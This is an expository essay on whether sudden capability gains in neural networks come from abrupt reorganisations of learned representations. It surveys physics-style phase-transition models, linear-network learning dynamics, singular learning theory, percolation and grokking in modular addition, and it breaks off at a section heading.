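# Representational phase transitions in neural networks: do abrupt changes in learned representations explain sudden capability gains?

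## The claim and its four parts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and performance on most tasks also improves gradually. But a network can score near chance for a long stretch and then master a task within a small fraction of the training time. Researchers call this abrupt learning. One explanation, borrowed from physics, compares it to freezing. Water cools gradually until, at one temperature, its molecules take up a new arrangement and it turns to ice. A network's internal encoding of its task may rearrange in a similar way, producing the new ability.

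One of the clearest and oldest cases comes from *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (Pollack, 1991). Pollack trained a network with 18 trainable weights to read a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and report whether the number of 1s was odd. The training set held 13 strings, none longer than five digits. Pollack saved the weights after every epoch (one pass through the training set) and later tested each saved version on long strings of only 1s, where the right answer flips with every extra digit. By epoch 80 the network was getting better at telling short strings apart. At epoch 84 its output on long strings still settled at a single value, around 0.6, so it could not distinguish fifty 1s from fifty-one. At epoch 85 the output began to alternate. The gap between its outputs for odd and even strings was small at first but widened quickly, and after about 200 epochs the network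 handled strings far longer than any in its training set. Pollack called this "induction by phase transition", using the term more loosely than physicists do.

The general claim is that neural networks gain abilities suddenly because their internal representations reorganise suddenly. A stronger version adds that reward drives the reorganisation, that the result is symbol-like structure, and that training keeps pulling the network towards that structure.

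### Looking inside a network

A recent experiment illustrates most of the vocabulary needed to test any of this. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers (the standard design for language models, here with about 90 million weights) on a pattern game. The model reads five arbitrary tokens, which are words or word-like units. The first three follow either the pattern ABA, as in "cup key cup", or ABB, as in "cup key key". The last two are new, say "sun hat", and the model has to continue the pattern with "sun" after ABA or "hat" after ABB.

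For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of 768 numbers, called activations. Activations change with every input, while weights change only during training. Each list is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the arrangement of these points is the activation geometry. It includes how far apart two inputs lie, in which direction they differ, whether inputs form clusters, and how many of the dimensions they actually use. The network's representation of an input, or of an intermediate result, is the pattern of activations that encodes it.

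A training step is one update of the weights, usually computed from a small batch of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training, like Pollack's files from epochs 84 and 85. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Li and Webb averaged their results over three to five seeds because a jump in a single run may be due to chance.

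Two tools connect activations to behaviour. One is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some property from activations. Li and Webb trained probes to pick out the right answer under one pattern and then tested them under the other. The probes tracked a token's role, A or B, in the first five layers and the answer itself from the eighth layer on. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from presence alone.

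Patching goes further: researchers copy internal values from one run into another and check whether the behaviour follows. Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. While the model read a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activations at that token and added the ABB average. If the model then answered as if it had seen ABB, those activations carried the rule. The share of prompts on which this worked, which they call the flip rate, was close to 100% with vocabularies of 500 tokens or more.

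The last distinction is between two sources of training signal, labels and reward. When a network learns from labels, each example comes with the right answer, and the training step moves the network's output towards it. Predicting the next word of a text is learning from labels, because the text itself supplies the answer. When a network learns from reward, it produces its own answer and receives a score, without being shown a correct answer. The training step then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models use a form of this called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as receiving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no feedback on the steps in between.

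### Four parts that can come apart

The strong version of the claim contains four statements, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The capability rises abruptly: measured performance on a defined task climbs from a plateau within a short stretch of training or a small increase in model size.
2. The representation changes abruptly at about the same time.
3. The change in the representation causes the rise in capability.
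4. Reward drives the change, and the end state is a symbolic attractor.

Each of these parts can be true even if the next is false, though it is easy to assume that one implies the next.

Suppose a network does ten-step sums and earns a point only when all ten steps are right. If its reliability on a single step climbs steadily from 50% to 95%, its score starts at 0.1%, reaches only 11% when single steps are 80% reliable, and then rises quickly to 60%. The measured capability can therefore rise abruptly without any abrupt change inside the network.

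Suppose the engineers shrink the training steps halfway through a run. The weights then jitter less, which makes the score jump and the clusters of activations tighten. Capability and representation change together, but neither causes the other. So timing alone is weak evidence that one causes the other. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, used reward to train recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in as they read a sequence. The task was to judge one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. Accuracy rose from its plateau of 0.5 just as two stable decision states formed in the activations, which is probably not a coincidence but shows only a correlation.

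Causation can hold without reward or symbols. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a small transformer learns to predict line breaks in synthetic text of fixed width. The ability appears at the same time as a one-dimensional curve in the activations, and position along the curve encodes how many characters the line already has. Deleting the activation dimensions that contain the curve has no effect early in training, but does more damage as the curve forms. This is much stronger evidence for part 3 than a coincidence in time. But the network learned from labels rather than reward, and a smooth curve is nearly the opposite of a set of symbols.

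Part 4 combines several claims. Li and Webb's models learned representations of abstract roles without reward. Kononov and colleagues did use reward, and they found a continuous surface that encoded the incoming evidence alongside the two decision states, often with oscillating activity. Networks that learned the same task from labels settled almost exclusively on simple resting states. This comparison counts slightly against the idea that reward in particular favours discrete structure.

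### Two balls, two bowls

An attractor is a state that a system approaches from nearby and returns to after a push. The usual example is a ball in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever on the side you release it. The idea can be applied to neural networks in two ways, and writers do not always make clear which one they mean.

In an attractor of computation, the ball's position represents the network's current activations, and the fixed weights determine the bowl's shape. The ball rolls as the network runs, and if a small disturbance shifts the activations, they return. The bowl may have several separate hollows. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) explains that a network with these discrete attractors can clean up a noisy input because all states near a given hollow settle in the same place. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) notes that competing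 interpretations of an ambiguous input can occupy different hollows.

The bottom can also be a level groove, along which the ball can rest anywhere. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues, in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025), studied 97 recurrent networks learning short-term memory tasks. Test accuracy and the number of resting states rose sharply at the same point in training. In one network they analyzed in detail, the new structure was approximately a groove. So an abrupt gain can come with a new attractor of computation that is continuous.

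An attractor of training is like the bottom of a bowl into which a ball rolls. The ball's position represents all the network's weights, and it changes as training proceeds. The data and the training rule determine the bowl's shape, and different random seeds start the ball at different points on the rim. If a solution is an attractor, runs with different seeds reach it, and if someone disturbs the weights, further training brings them back to it.

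A network can have an attractor of computation without an attractor of training, and the reverse. Pollack's network had an attractor of computation throughout training, which was a single resting value up to epoch 84 and a two-beat cycle from epoch 85. We can't tell from one run whether training would find the two-beat cycle from other starting weights. Part 4 needs an attractor of training, since reward has to bring different runs to the same symbol-like organisation. Attractors of computation also matter to Part 4 because they are the obvious way for a network that computes with continuous values to hold a discrete state steady.

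### What "symbolic" has to mean

Part 4 is nearly impossible to refute if any tidy cluster of activations counts as a symbol. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026), a paper about brains, gives a usable definition with three conditions. A symbolic representation occupies one of a set of discrete states, with no gradient between them. Its role does not depend on the scale, intensity or sensory channel of the input that produced it. It can also combine with other representations according to rules, so the same unit can fill different positions in a structure.

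Each condition corresponds to something measurable in a network. Activations should fall into separate groups. Each activation should stay in its group when the experimenter changes the content, for instance by replacing every token. If the experimenter patches the state into a new context, it should function there as the rule specifies.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests because models that work in quite different ways can score equally well. In one of Li and Webb's experiments, each token in a share of the vocabulary appeared in training only as A or only as B, so a model could rely on the roles of individual tokens and ignore the pattern. On new prompts that kept those roles, accuracy was near its maximum whatever the share. The flip rate, measured on prompts that reversed the roles, fell from 98% when no token had a fixed role to almost zero when all of them did.

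In the same experiments, the capability gain and the symbolic structure could appear at different times. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the standard model reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still zero. The flip rate rose sharply only after about 6.5 times as much training, long after accuracy had no room left to improve. In a much smaller model, with about half a million weights, the flip rate was already 96% when accuracy converged. Whether symbolic structure appears with the ability or well after it can therefore depend on model size.

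These are small models and a toy task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found related mechanisms in full-sized pretrained language models, where some components turn tokens into abstract variables and others apply the pattern to those variables. Li and Webb's models reproduced only the part that infers the rule, and used a different method to apply the rule to the new tokens.

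### Where the idea comes from

The claim has no single author. Pollack linked a sudden internal change to a sudden ability. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) reviews the long history in robotics of linking attractors to symbols. A robot's body and controller typically have only a few stable gaits. Each gait is an attractor of computation, distinct from the others and persistent, so another network could treat it as a "proto-symbol".

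The idea that symbols might be an attractor of training appears in the work of the psychologist Whitney Tabor. In *Dynamical Insight into Structure in Connectionist Models*, Tabor (2009) trained small recurrent networks to predict the next letter in an artificial language with nested phrases. In this language "abc" is a sentence, and so is "aabcbc", which has one "abc" nested inside another. Nesting of unlimited depth requires a stack, a memory from which items are retrieved in reverse order, and the standard machine with a stack is the pushdown automaton.

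Tabor plotted one network's activations during training. They started as a single point, lay along a line after 550 epochs, and formed an infinite lattice after 1,000. By epoch 10,000 the lattice had become finite, and the states that predict "b" were separating from the states that predict "c". At epoch 51,174 the two groups had separated completely, and the network behaved almost exactly like a pushdown automaton. Nine networks trained on sentences of up to nine letters got 99.4% of predictions right on sentences of ten to fifteen letters.

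Networks trained on other small samples of the language converged on the same behaviour, which Tabor took as a sign that the ideal machine is "a kind of attractor for the learning process". On this account, symbolic models are idealised behaviours that real networks rarely if ever reach, but that influence learning as an attractor influences a trajectory. Symbolic theories can then have a causal role without being literally true of the network.

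The evidence for this idea is limited. Tabor gave the networks the smallest number of units that could solve the task well and fixed at zero the connections that the known solution does not need, which left few other solutions for training to reach. Tabor also only tentatively interprets the stages as true bifurcations (qualitative changes in a system's dynamics). The training targets were the correct next-letter probabilities, so reward played no part.

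Two recent papers apply the idea to language models. Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, describe reasoning as a phase transition in activation geometry, from a diffuse "liquid" to a "solid" of stable, reusable units. They track a measure that is high when a few activations dominate the rest. In a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, it jumps from about 0.69 to 0.90 near the twentieth layer, while in models with one to three billion parameters it never passes 0.75. But this jump occurs across the layers of a model that has already been trained, so it doesn't show what happened during training when the ability appeared.

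Hu and colleagues come closest to the whole claim. They trained a transformer with about 14,000 parameters on a small sliding puzzle with 120 positions, from a random start and using only reward. They count two histories of moves as the same state if the network's predictions for everything that follows are practically identical. Between epochs 10 and 1,000, the number of these states fell roughly tenfold, leaving a sparse tree of shared routes, and they compare the process to freezing. Reward drives this change, and the outcome is discrete. But because the states are defined by the network's outputs, the result doesn't show how its activations are arranged. The success rate also kept rising slowly after the tree's main structure had formed.

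## Phase-transition models borrowed from physics

Researchers have proposed several mathematical models that could make the comparison with freezing precise. The models differ in whether the abrupt change occurs in the weights, the loss (the error score that training reduces), or a web of learned facts, and in whether that change is a phase transition in the physics sense.

### What makes a phase transition

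Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The experimenter varies the control parameter, such as temperature, and the value of the order parameter distinguishes the phases. The order parameter can be density for water and steam, and for iron it is magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms' magnetic directions align.

At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. Water at 100 °C and normal air pressure turns into steam that is about 1,600 times less dense, with no stable state in between. The two phases can coexist, as water and steam do in a boiling kettle. First-order transitions also show hysteresis, meaning that the switching point depends on the direction of the change. Ice melts at 0 °C, but very clean water can stay liquid far below that temperature. Hysteresis occurs because each phase sits in its own valley of the free energy, a quantity that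 combines a state's energy with the number of microscopic arrangements that produce it. Changing the temperature raises one valley relative to the other, but the substance can stay in the higher valley until a disturbance carries it over the ridge between them.

At a continuous transition, the order parameter has a kink instead of a jump. As iron warms, its magnetisation shrinks continuously, reaches zero at about 770 °C and stays there. The two phases do not coexist, and the transition temperature is the same for heating and cooling.

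The jump and the kink are exact only in an infinitely large system. In any finite system, the curve is smooth. Suppose N particles must all be in phase A or all in phase B, and B's free energy is lower by δ per particle, in units of thermal energy. The odds of finding B are then e^(Nδ) to 1. Raising the chance of B from 10% to 90% requires increasing δ by 4.4/N. For 100 particles, that is 0.044, so the switch is visibly gradual. A gram of water has about 3 × 10²² molecules, so its switch is far too narrow to measure.

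In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) applies this definition to neural networks. An ability has a sharp transition if its curve is smooth for every finite model but approaches a curve with a sharp change as the models grow. Physicists test for this with finite-size scaling. Near a real transition, the curves for different sizes have the same shape and differ only in width, which shrinks as a fixed power of the size. An experimenter can train networks of several sizes and check whether the rise narrows in this way. Zhao treats talk of phase transitions as merely qualitative unless it includes a scaling limit and an order parameter.

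Much of the field uses "phase transition" more loosely. Barez and colleagues apply it to any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, whether or not the shift is discontinuous. Most of the examples they discuss are abrupt learning, which can be studied without taking an infinite limit. But a steep curve alone does not justify conclusions that hold only for phase transitions in the strict sense, such as that two distinct phases must exist.

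### Why two layers of weights produce a plateau

The best-understood model of abrupt learning has no phase transition when the jump occurs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. Because there is no nonlinearity between them, the matrices could be merged into one without changing what the network can compute, but training two matrices is still quite different from training one.

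The analysis splits the training data into independent patterns of association, called modes. If the task is to list the properties of living things, one mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Each mode has a strength s in the data. The network's version of the mode has a strength u, which is the product of a first-layer weight a and a second-layer weight b. This strength starts near zero and has to grow to s.

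Gradient descent, the standard rule that moves weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − ab) and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). So each layer learns at a speed set by the other layer's weight, and when both are tiny, neither moves much. If the two weights start equal, the mode strength follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a unit of time inversely proportional to the learning rate. With a starting strength u0, the solution is

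u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u0).

When s = 1, the mode reaches half its final strength at 3.45τ if u0 = 0.001 and at 6.91τ if u0 = 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% lasts 2.20τ in both cases, so smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but don't make the jump any faster. On a plot of the whole run, the jump looks sharper in the second case because it takes up a smaller share of the time axis.

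This curve is smooth, and no single moment on it marks a transition. The control parameter, if the term applies at all, is training time, and u is the order parameter. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that the rise can become arbitrarily short relative to the plateau as the starting weights go to zero. This is a true sharp limit, but it is taken in the size of the starting weights, not the size of the network.

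They also compared the network with one that has a single layer of weights. In the single-layer network, a strength that starts from zero follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so it rises fastest at the start and reaches half its final value after 0.69τ. The two networks can compute exactly the same functions, so the plateau comes entirely from the two-layer network's learning dynamics, in which each layer learns slowly while the other layer's weights are small.

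Stronger modes rise earlier. With u0 = 0.001, a mode of strength 0.5 is halfway to its final value at 6.2τ, well after the mode of strength 1. A network with several modes therefore learns in steps, picking up broad distinctions before fine ones. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula reasonably approximated learning in linear networks with small random starting weights and in a nonlinear network on the same task. They expected the agreement with nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

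The model describes representations as well as loss. Saxe and colleagues derived that an item's hidden activation along a mode's axis is proportional to the square root of the mode's strength. As the animal–plant mode grows, the representations of canary and salmon move away from those of oak and rose, and later they separate from each other. Each step increases the number of dimensions in use, so the process is unlike the condensation of a liquid.

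Because of that square root, the hidden activations change noticeably before the output does. With s = 1 and u0 = 0.000001, the activations cover 10% of their final distance by 4.6τ, while the output reaches 10% of its final strength only at 5.8τ. Both measurements track the same variable on different scales, but an experimenter looking for early warnings would see the representation change first and might conclude that it caused the gain.

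### From one saddle to the next

The point a = b = 0 is a saddle of the loss. The gradient is zero there, and the loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign but rises if they grow with opposite signs. Training starts close to this point, where the gradient is small, so the weights change slowly at first. After the network has learned one mode, it comes near another saddle, where the next mode is still close to zero. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

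*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the idea beyond linear networks. It analyzes networks built from units, which can be neurons, image filters or attention heads (components that move information between tokens). Suppose a network with one unit has reached the lowest loss it can, and a second unit is then added with all its weights set to zero. In many architectures, the larger network computes the same function as before and the slope of its loss is still zero, so the gradient gives training no direction to move in. Under mild conditions this point is a saddle, and the loss can be reduced along a path that brings the second unit into use.

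On this account, a plateau is a period in which a wide network behaves like a narrower one. Zhang and colleagues simulated six two-layer designs, including image-style networks and a simplified form of attention. Each paused at a solution that needed a single unit before settling on one that needed two.

The theory also predicts when the steps should disappear. In linear networks, the steps come from differences in strength between the modes in the data. When the strongest mode has grown to a size of about 1, the next is roughly ε^(1 − s2/s1), where ε is the scale of the starting weights and s1 and s2 are the strengths of the two modes. If ε = 0.001 and the second mode is half as strong as the first, its size at that point is about 0.03, and there will be two clear steps. If it is 90% as strong, its size is about 0.5, and the steps run together. In networks whose units respond to the square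 of their weights, such as simplified attention, the steps come instead from differences between units at the start of training. An experimenter can therefore test the model by changing the data or the starting weights and checking whether the plateau moves as predicted.

It is unclear how much of this holds for the deep networks used in practice. The resting points exist in a wide range of designs, but Zhang and colleagues analyse the path between them only for two-layer networks, and partly by heuristic argument. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied deep networks with a common nonlinearity. They proved that in the best direction of escape from the starting saddle, each deeper layer has one dominant component, which in layer 16 is at least twice as large as any other. But this result covers only the first escape. *Learning Neural Networks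 by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle learning over a whole training run as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

### A strict threshold in the same linear network

The two-layer linear network does have a phase transition of the strict kind, but it depends on the data and not on training time. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden in noise: a group of items that share a group of features more often than chance would produce. They defined the category's coherence as

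C = SNR × (items in category × features in category) / √(all items × all features),

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is 1 if, for example, members have each feature 60% of the time and other items have it 20% of the time. Using the mathematics of large random matrices, they showed that a network does not learn the category at all if C is 1 or less. Above 1, it learns the category better as C increases.

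With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, the threshold is about 1,265 item–feature pairs. A category of 35 items and 35 features (1,225 pairs) falls just below it, and one of 36 items and 36 features (1,296 pairs) falls just above. Coherence is the control parameter, and the order parameter is how closely the network's learned category matches the true one. This match grows continuously from zero, as magnetisation does in cooling iron.

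So the same small network can have a phase transition at a threshold in the data and also show an abrupt rise during training that is not a phase transition. We can infer little about one from evidence for the other.

### Singular learning theory: a switch in the amount of data

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, starts from statistics instead of the path the weights take during training. It describes a Bayesian learner that, after seeing n examples, assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, a distribution called the posterior. A region of weight space receives a large share of the posterior if its weights fit the data well or if it contains a great many settings that fit nearly as well as its best one.

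The free energy combines the two:

F ≈ nL + λ·ln n.

Here L is the loss per example at the region's best point and λ is its learning coefficient. The region with the lowest F has most of the probability. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives the full formula, which also has a ln ln n term and a bounded remainder, both of which grow more slowly than the terms shown here.

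The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the maximum allowed loss decreases. If the loss near the best point is w², the weights with a loss below ε fill an interval whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A solution with a small λ is simple in the sense that its weights need little precision. Networks are "singular" because many settings of the weights compute the same function, so there are directions along which the loss does not change.

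Suppose region A has L = 0.02 and λ = 5, and region B has L = 0.01 and λ = 20. B fits better but is more complex. With 10,000 examples, F is about 246 for A and 284 for B, so nearly all the probability is on A. With 20,000 examples, F is about 450 for A and 398 for B, so nearly all of it is on B. The two F values are equal near 14,400 examples. Ignoring the smaller terms, B's share of the probability rises from 10% to 90% over roughly 490 examples, about 3% of the data seen by then.

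The control parameter is the number of examples, and the phase is the region where the posterior concentrates. This closely resembles a first-order transition, in which one minimum of the free energy replaces another as the lowest. The same idea underlies a theory of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data.

This Bayesian analysis does not describe a training run, in which the amount of data is usually fixed and the number of steps increases. At any moment the network has one setting of its weights, and it can only move downhill from there, with some noise. A Bayesian learner with 20,000 examples prefers B, however high the ridge between A and B, but gradient descent might stay in A indefinitely. It might also leave A after a delay that depends on the starting weights, as in the linear network, and the formula for F does not include the starting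 weights. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions* makes this distinction in its title. A jump at a certain training step is a dynamical transition, and it confirms a Bayesian prediction only if someone also shows that the dynamical and Bayesian transitions coincide.

The theory has nevertheless produced a useful measurement, the local learning coefficient, which estimates λ around the weights that a training run has reached. Researchers compute it by sampling nearby weights and recording how the loss changes. Barez and colleagues report that in transformers the coefficient changes at points in training when known internal structures form. They also note that the evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers already knew about these events and matched the changes to them afterwards. Nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. For now it is a promising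 way to detect change in the weights, but the results are weak evidence that networks follow the free-energy formula as they train.

### Percolation: when facts join up

Percolation theory describes how isolated pieces become connected. When links are drawn between random pairs from a large number of points, the points form only small clusters if they average fewer than one link each. Above an average of one link per point, a single giant cluster appears. Its share S of all points satisfies S = 1 − e^(−cS), where c is the average number of links per point. The share is 0 at c = 1, 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2.

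*A Percolation Model of Emergence*, by Lubana and colleagues (2024), applies percolation to learning. In Zhao's summary, the points are concepts or local regularities of a grammar, and two points are linked if they can be combined. A capability appears when the regularities it needs are all in one connected cluster.

The model explains how steady learning could produce a sudden ability. Suppose a task requires the network to connect two randomly chosen facts, and the network succeeds only if both are in the giant cluster. The success rate is then S². It is zero up to c = 1, 3% at c = 1.1 and 34% at c = 1.5, even though the network adds links at a constant rate.

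This is a phase transition in the strict sense, and a continuous one. The average number of links is the control parameter, and the giant cluster's share is the order parameter. In random graphs, the width of the critical region shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of points. A task with 1,000 times as many regularities should therefore show a threshold about ten times narrower, which researchers can test with finite-size scaling.

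The percolation model's weakness is in applying a result about graphs to neural networks. Real facts do not combine at random, and a different pattern of links would give a different threshold and curve. The model also doesn't specify what a link is in a trained network, which could be a direction in the activations, a group of weights or something else. Researchers who count links by testing the network's behaviour risk measuring the capability twice. Percolation gives a reason to expect thresholds, but it would explain a particular threshold only if researchers could identify the links independently of behaviour and count them before the ability appeared.

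### An attention layer with two solutions

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model of Dot-Product Attention*, Cui, Behrens, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2024) studied a model closer to the parts of a real language model, a single attention layer simple enough to analyse exactly. An attention layer sets how much each token draws on every other token. It can do so by position, for instance by always drawing on the previous token, or by content, drawing on tokens with a related meaning. The layer they studied could learn either method.

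They calculated the lowest point of the training loss in the limit where the number of dimensions of each token and the number of training examples both grow without bound at a fixed ratio. The lowest point is a positional solution when the ratio of examples to dimensions is small, and a semantic solution when the ratio exceeds a critical value.

The model meets every part of the strict definition. The ratio is the control parameter, the order parameters measure how well the learned weights align with the position signal and with the direction that carries meaning, and the limit is explicit. The transition separates two methods of computation, which interpretability researchers could recognise inside a network because the attention pattern should depend on the words only above the threshold.

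Zhao describes a related result for a simplified attention layer that learns to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. In a similar infinite limit, the layer memorises its training tasks if there are too few distinct ones, and otherwise learns a method that works for new tasks.

These are the strongest cases for applying the physics term "phase transition" to deep learning. But the positional–semantic result concerns the best available solution for a given amount of data, not how or when gradient descent reaches it. "Semantic" also does not mean "symbolic" here, because the layer compares tokens by a continuous measure of similarity and nothing in the model forces its activations into discrete states.

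### Symbols from a contracting flow

*Why Neural Networks Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (Wang and Wang, 2025) presents a theory of symbolic structure. It treats a network's weights as a cloud of points, one for each unit, and training as a Wasserstein gradient flow, which moves the cloud towards lower loss.

Their result applies under geometric constraints such as group invariance, where certain transformations leave the problem unchanged. Addition on a clock face is an example, since rotating the whole face does not change how hours add up. Under such constraints, the flow separates into independent optimisation problems, each with its own function of the cloud, and at the same time the cloud can vary in fewer ways.

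The functions encode the algebraic conditions that a solution must satisfy. They are also ring homomorphisms, meaning that they turn sums of clouds into sums of values and products of clouds into products of values. This allows solutions to parts of a problem to combine into a solution of the whole, so a network that starts with a wide, high-dimensional search can end with a compositional solution that obeys the rules of algebra.

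This is suggestive but partial support for the claim that symbols are an attractor of training. In the theory, the symmetry of the task might lead training to favour symbolic solutions, even without reward. The contraction is progressive, so the theory does not predict an abrupt gain. "Symbolic" here means that the weights satisfy algebraic constraints, which is weaker than having discrete activation states that keep their role when the content changes. For example, a network could add hours correctly by representing them as angles on a circle, which is algebraically exact but continuous. Many tasks that language models perform, such as summarising an argument, have no obvious symmetry to which the theory could apply.

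### Which models reach the representations

| Model | What varies | What marks the change | Strict phase transition? | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear network | Training time | Strength of each mode | No, a smooth rise | Loss, weights and activations |
| Category in noise, same network | Coherence of the category | Match with the true category | Yes, continuous | Learned categories |
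| Saddle-to-saddle, general networks | Training time | Number of units in effective use | No | Loss and weights |
| Singular learning theory | Number of examples | Region that holds the posterior | Yes, as the data grow without limit | Loss and weights |
| Percolation | Links between learned regularities | Share in the giant cluster | Yes, continuous | An abstract graph |
| Positional–semantic attention | Examples per dimension | Alignment with position or meaning | Yes | Weights and attention patterns |
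| Contracting flow | Training time | Remaining degrees of freedom | No | Weights |

Only the linear network has a formula for the activations at every moment of training. In Saxe and colleagues' general solution, one can insert any invertible matrix after the first layer and undo it in the second. This leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged but can stretch, squeeze or tilt the hidden activations, which changes their distances and clusters. With small starting weights, the matrix is close to a rotation, which preserves distances, so the geometry follows from the data. With large starting weights, two networks can have the same loss but quite different activation geometry. A model can therefore correctly predict when the loss will fall without showing whether the representation reorganised.

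## Modular addition: generalising long after memorising

Researchers can most easily tell whether a network's representation reorganised when they fully understand the method the network uses. The best-studied example is a small transformer that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, 0 follows 6, so 5 + 4 = 2. Networks learning such tasks can show grokking, an extreme form of abrupt learning in which they start to get new examples right only long after memorising the training set.

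### The original experiment

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. A random share of each table's cells formed the training set, and the rest formed the test set. Memorising the training cells does not help with the others, so a network that only memorises scores about 1% on the test set.

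In the best-known run, the network trained on half of a table of about 9,300 equations. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps, or roughly 100,000 passes through the training data, to catch up.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of the table and found that removing each percentage point raised the median training time needed to generalise by 40–50%. When they trained on much more of the table, test accuracy closely followed training accuracy. The long delay is therefore typical only near the smallest dataset from which the network can generalise.

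### Adding by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, using weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights towards zero. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus, and the network's input layer turns a into the sine and cosine of that angle. The later layers combine the values for a and b with the school formula

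cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and the matching formula for the sine. This gives the position of a + b on the circle, where a full turn leads back to the start just as adding p does on the clock. The output score for each possible answer c is then a weighted sum, over several frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Every one of these cosines has its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

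Take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum, and the sine comes to 0.97. That is the position of 2 on the circle, at 102.9°. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 only | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
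|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, 2 scores highest, but 1 and 3 score almost as high. Adding frequencies widens the gap because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the next best answer 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies.

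Deletion experiments by Nanda and colleagues give strong evidence that the network depends on this representation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%. Each frequency corresponds to two directions in the last hidden layer's activations, one for its sine and one for its cosine. Deleting all ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by guessing uniformly.

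Training does not always produce this algorithm. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named it the "clock", found networks that had learned an alternative they called the "pizza", and showed that one network can run several algorithms in parallel.

A regular representation can also look messy if researchers analyse it in the wrong terms. Earlier work on modular multiplication had found a dense mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture looks dense because that analysis used the frequencies suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power of a fixed base and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. Since 3⁶ = 1, that equals 3³, which is 6, the remainder when 5 × 4 = 20 is divided by 7.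 In the right frequencies, the representation is about as sparse and readable as the one for addition.

### What happens during the plateau

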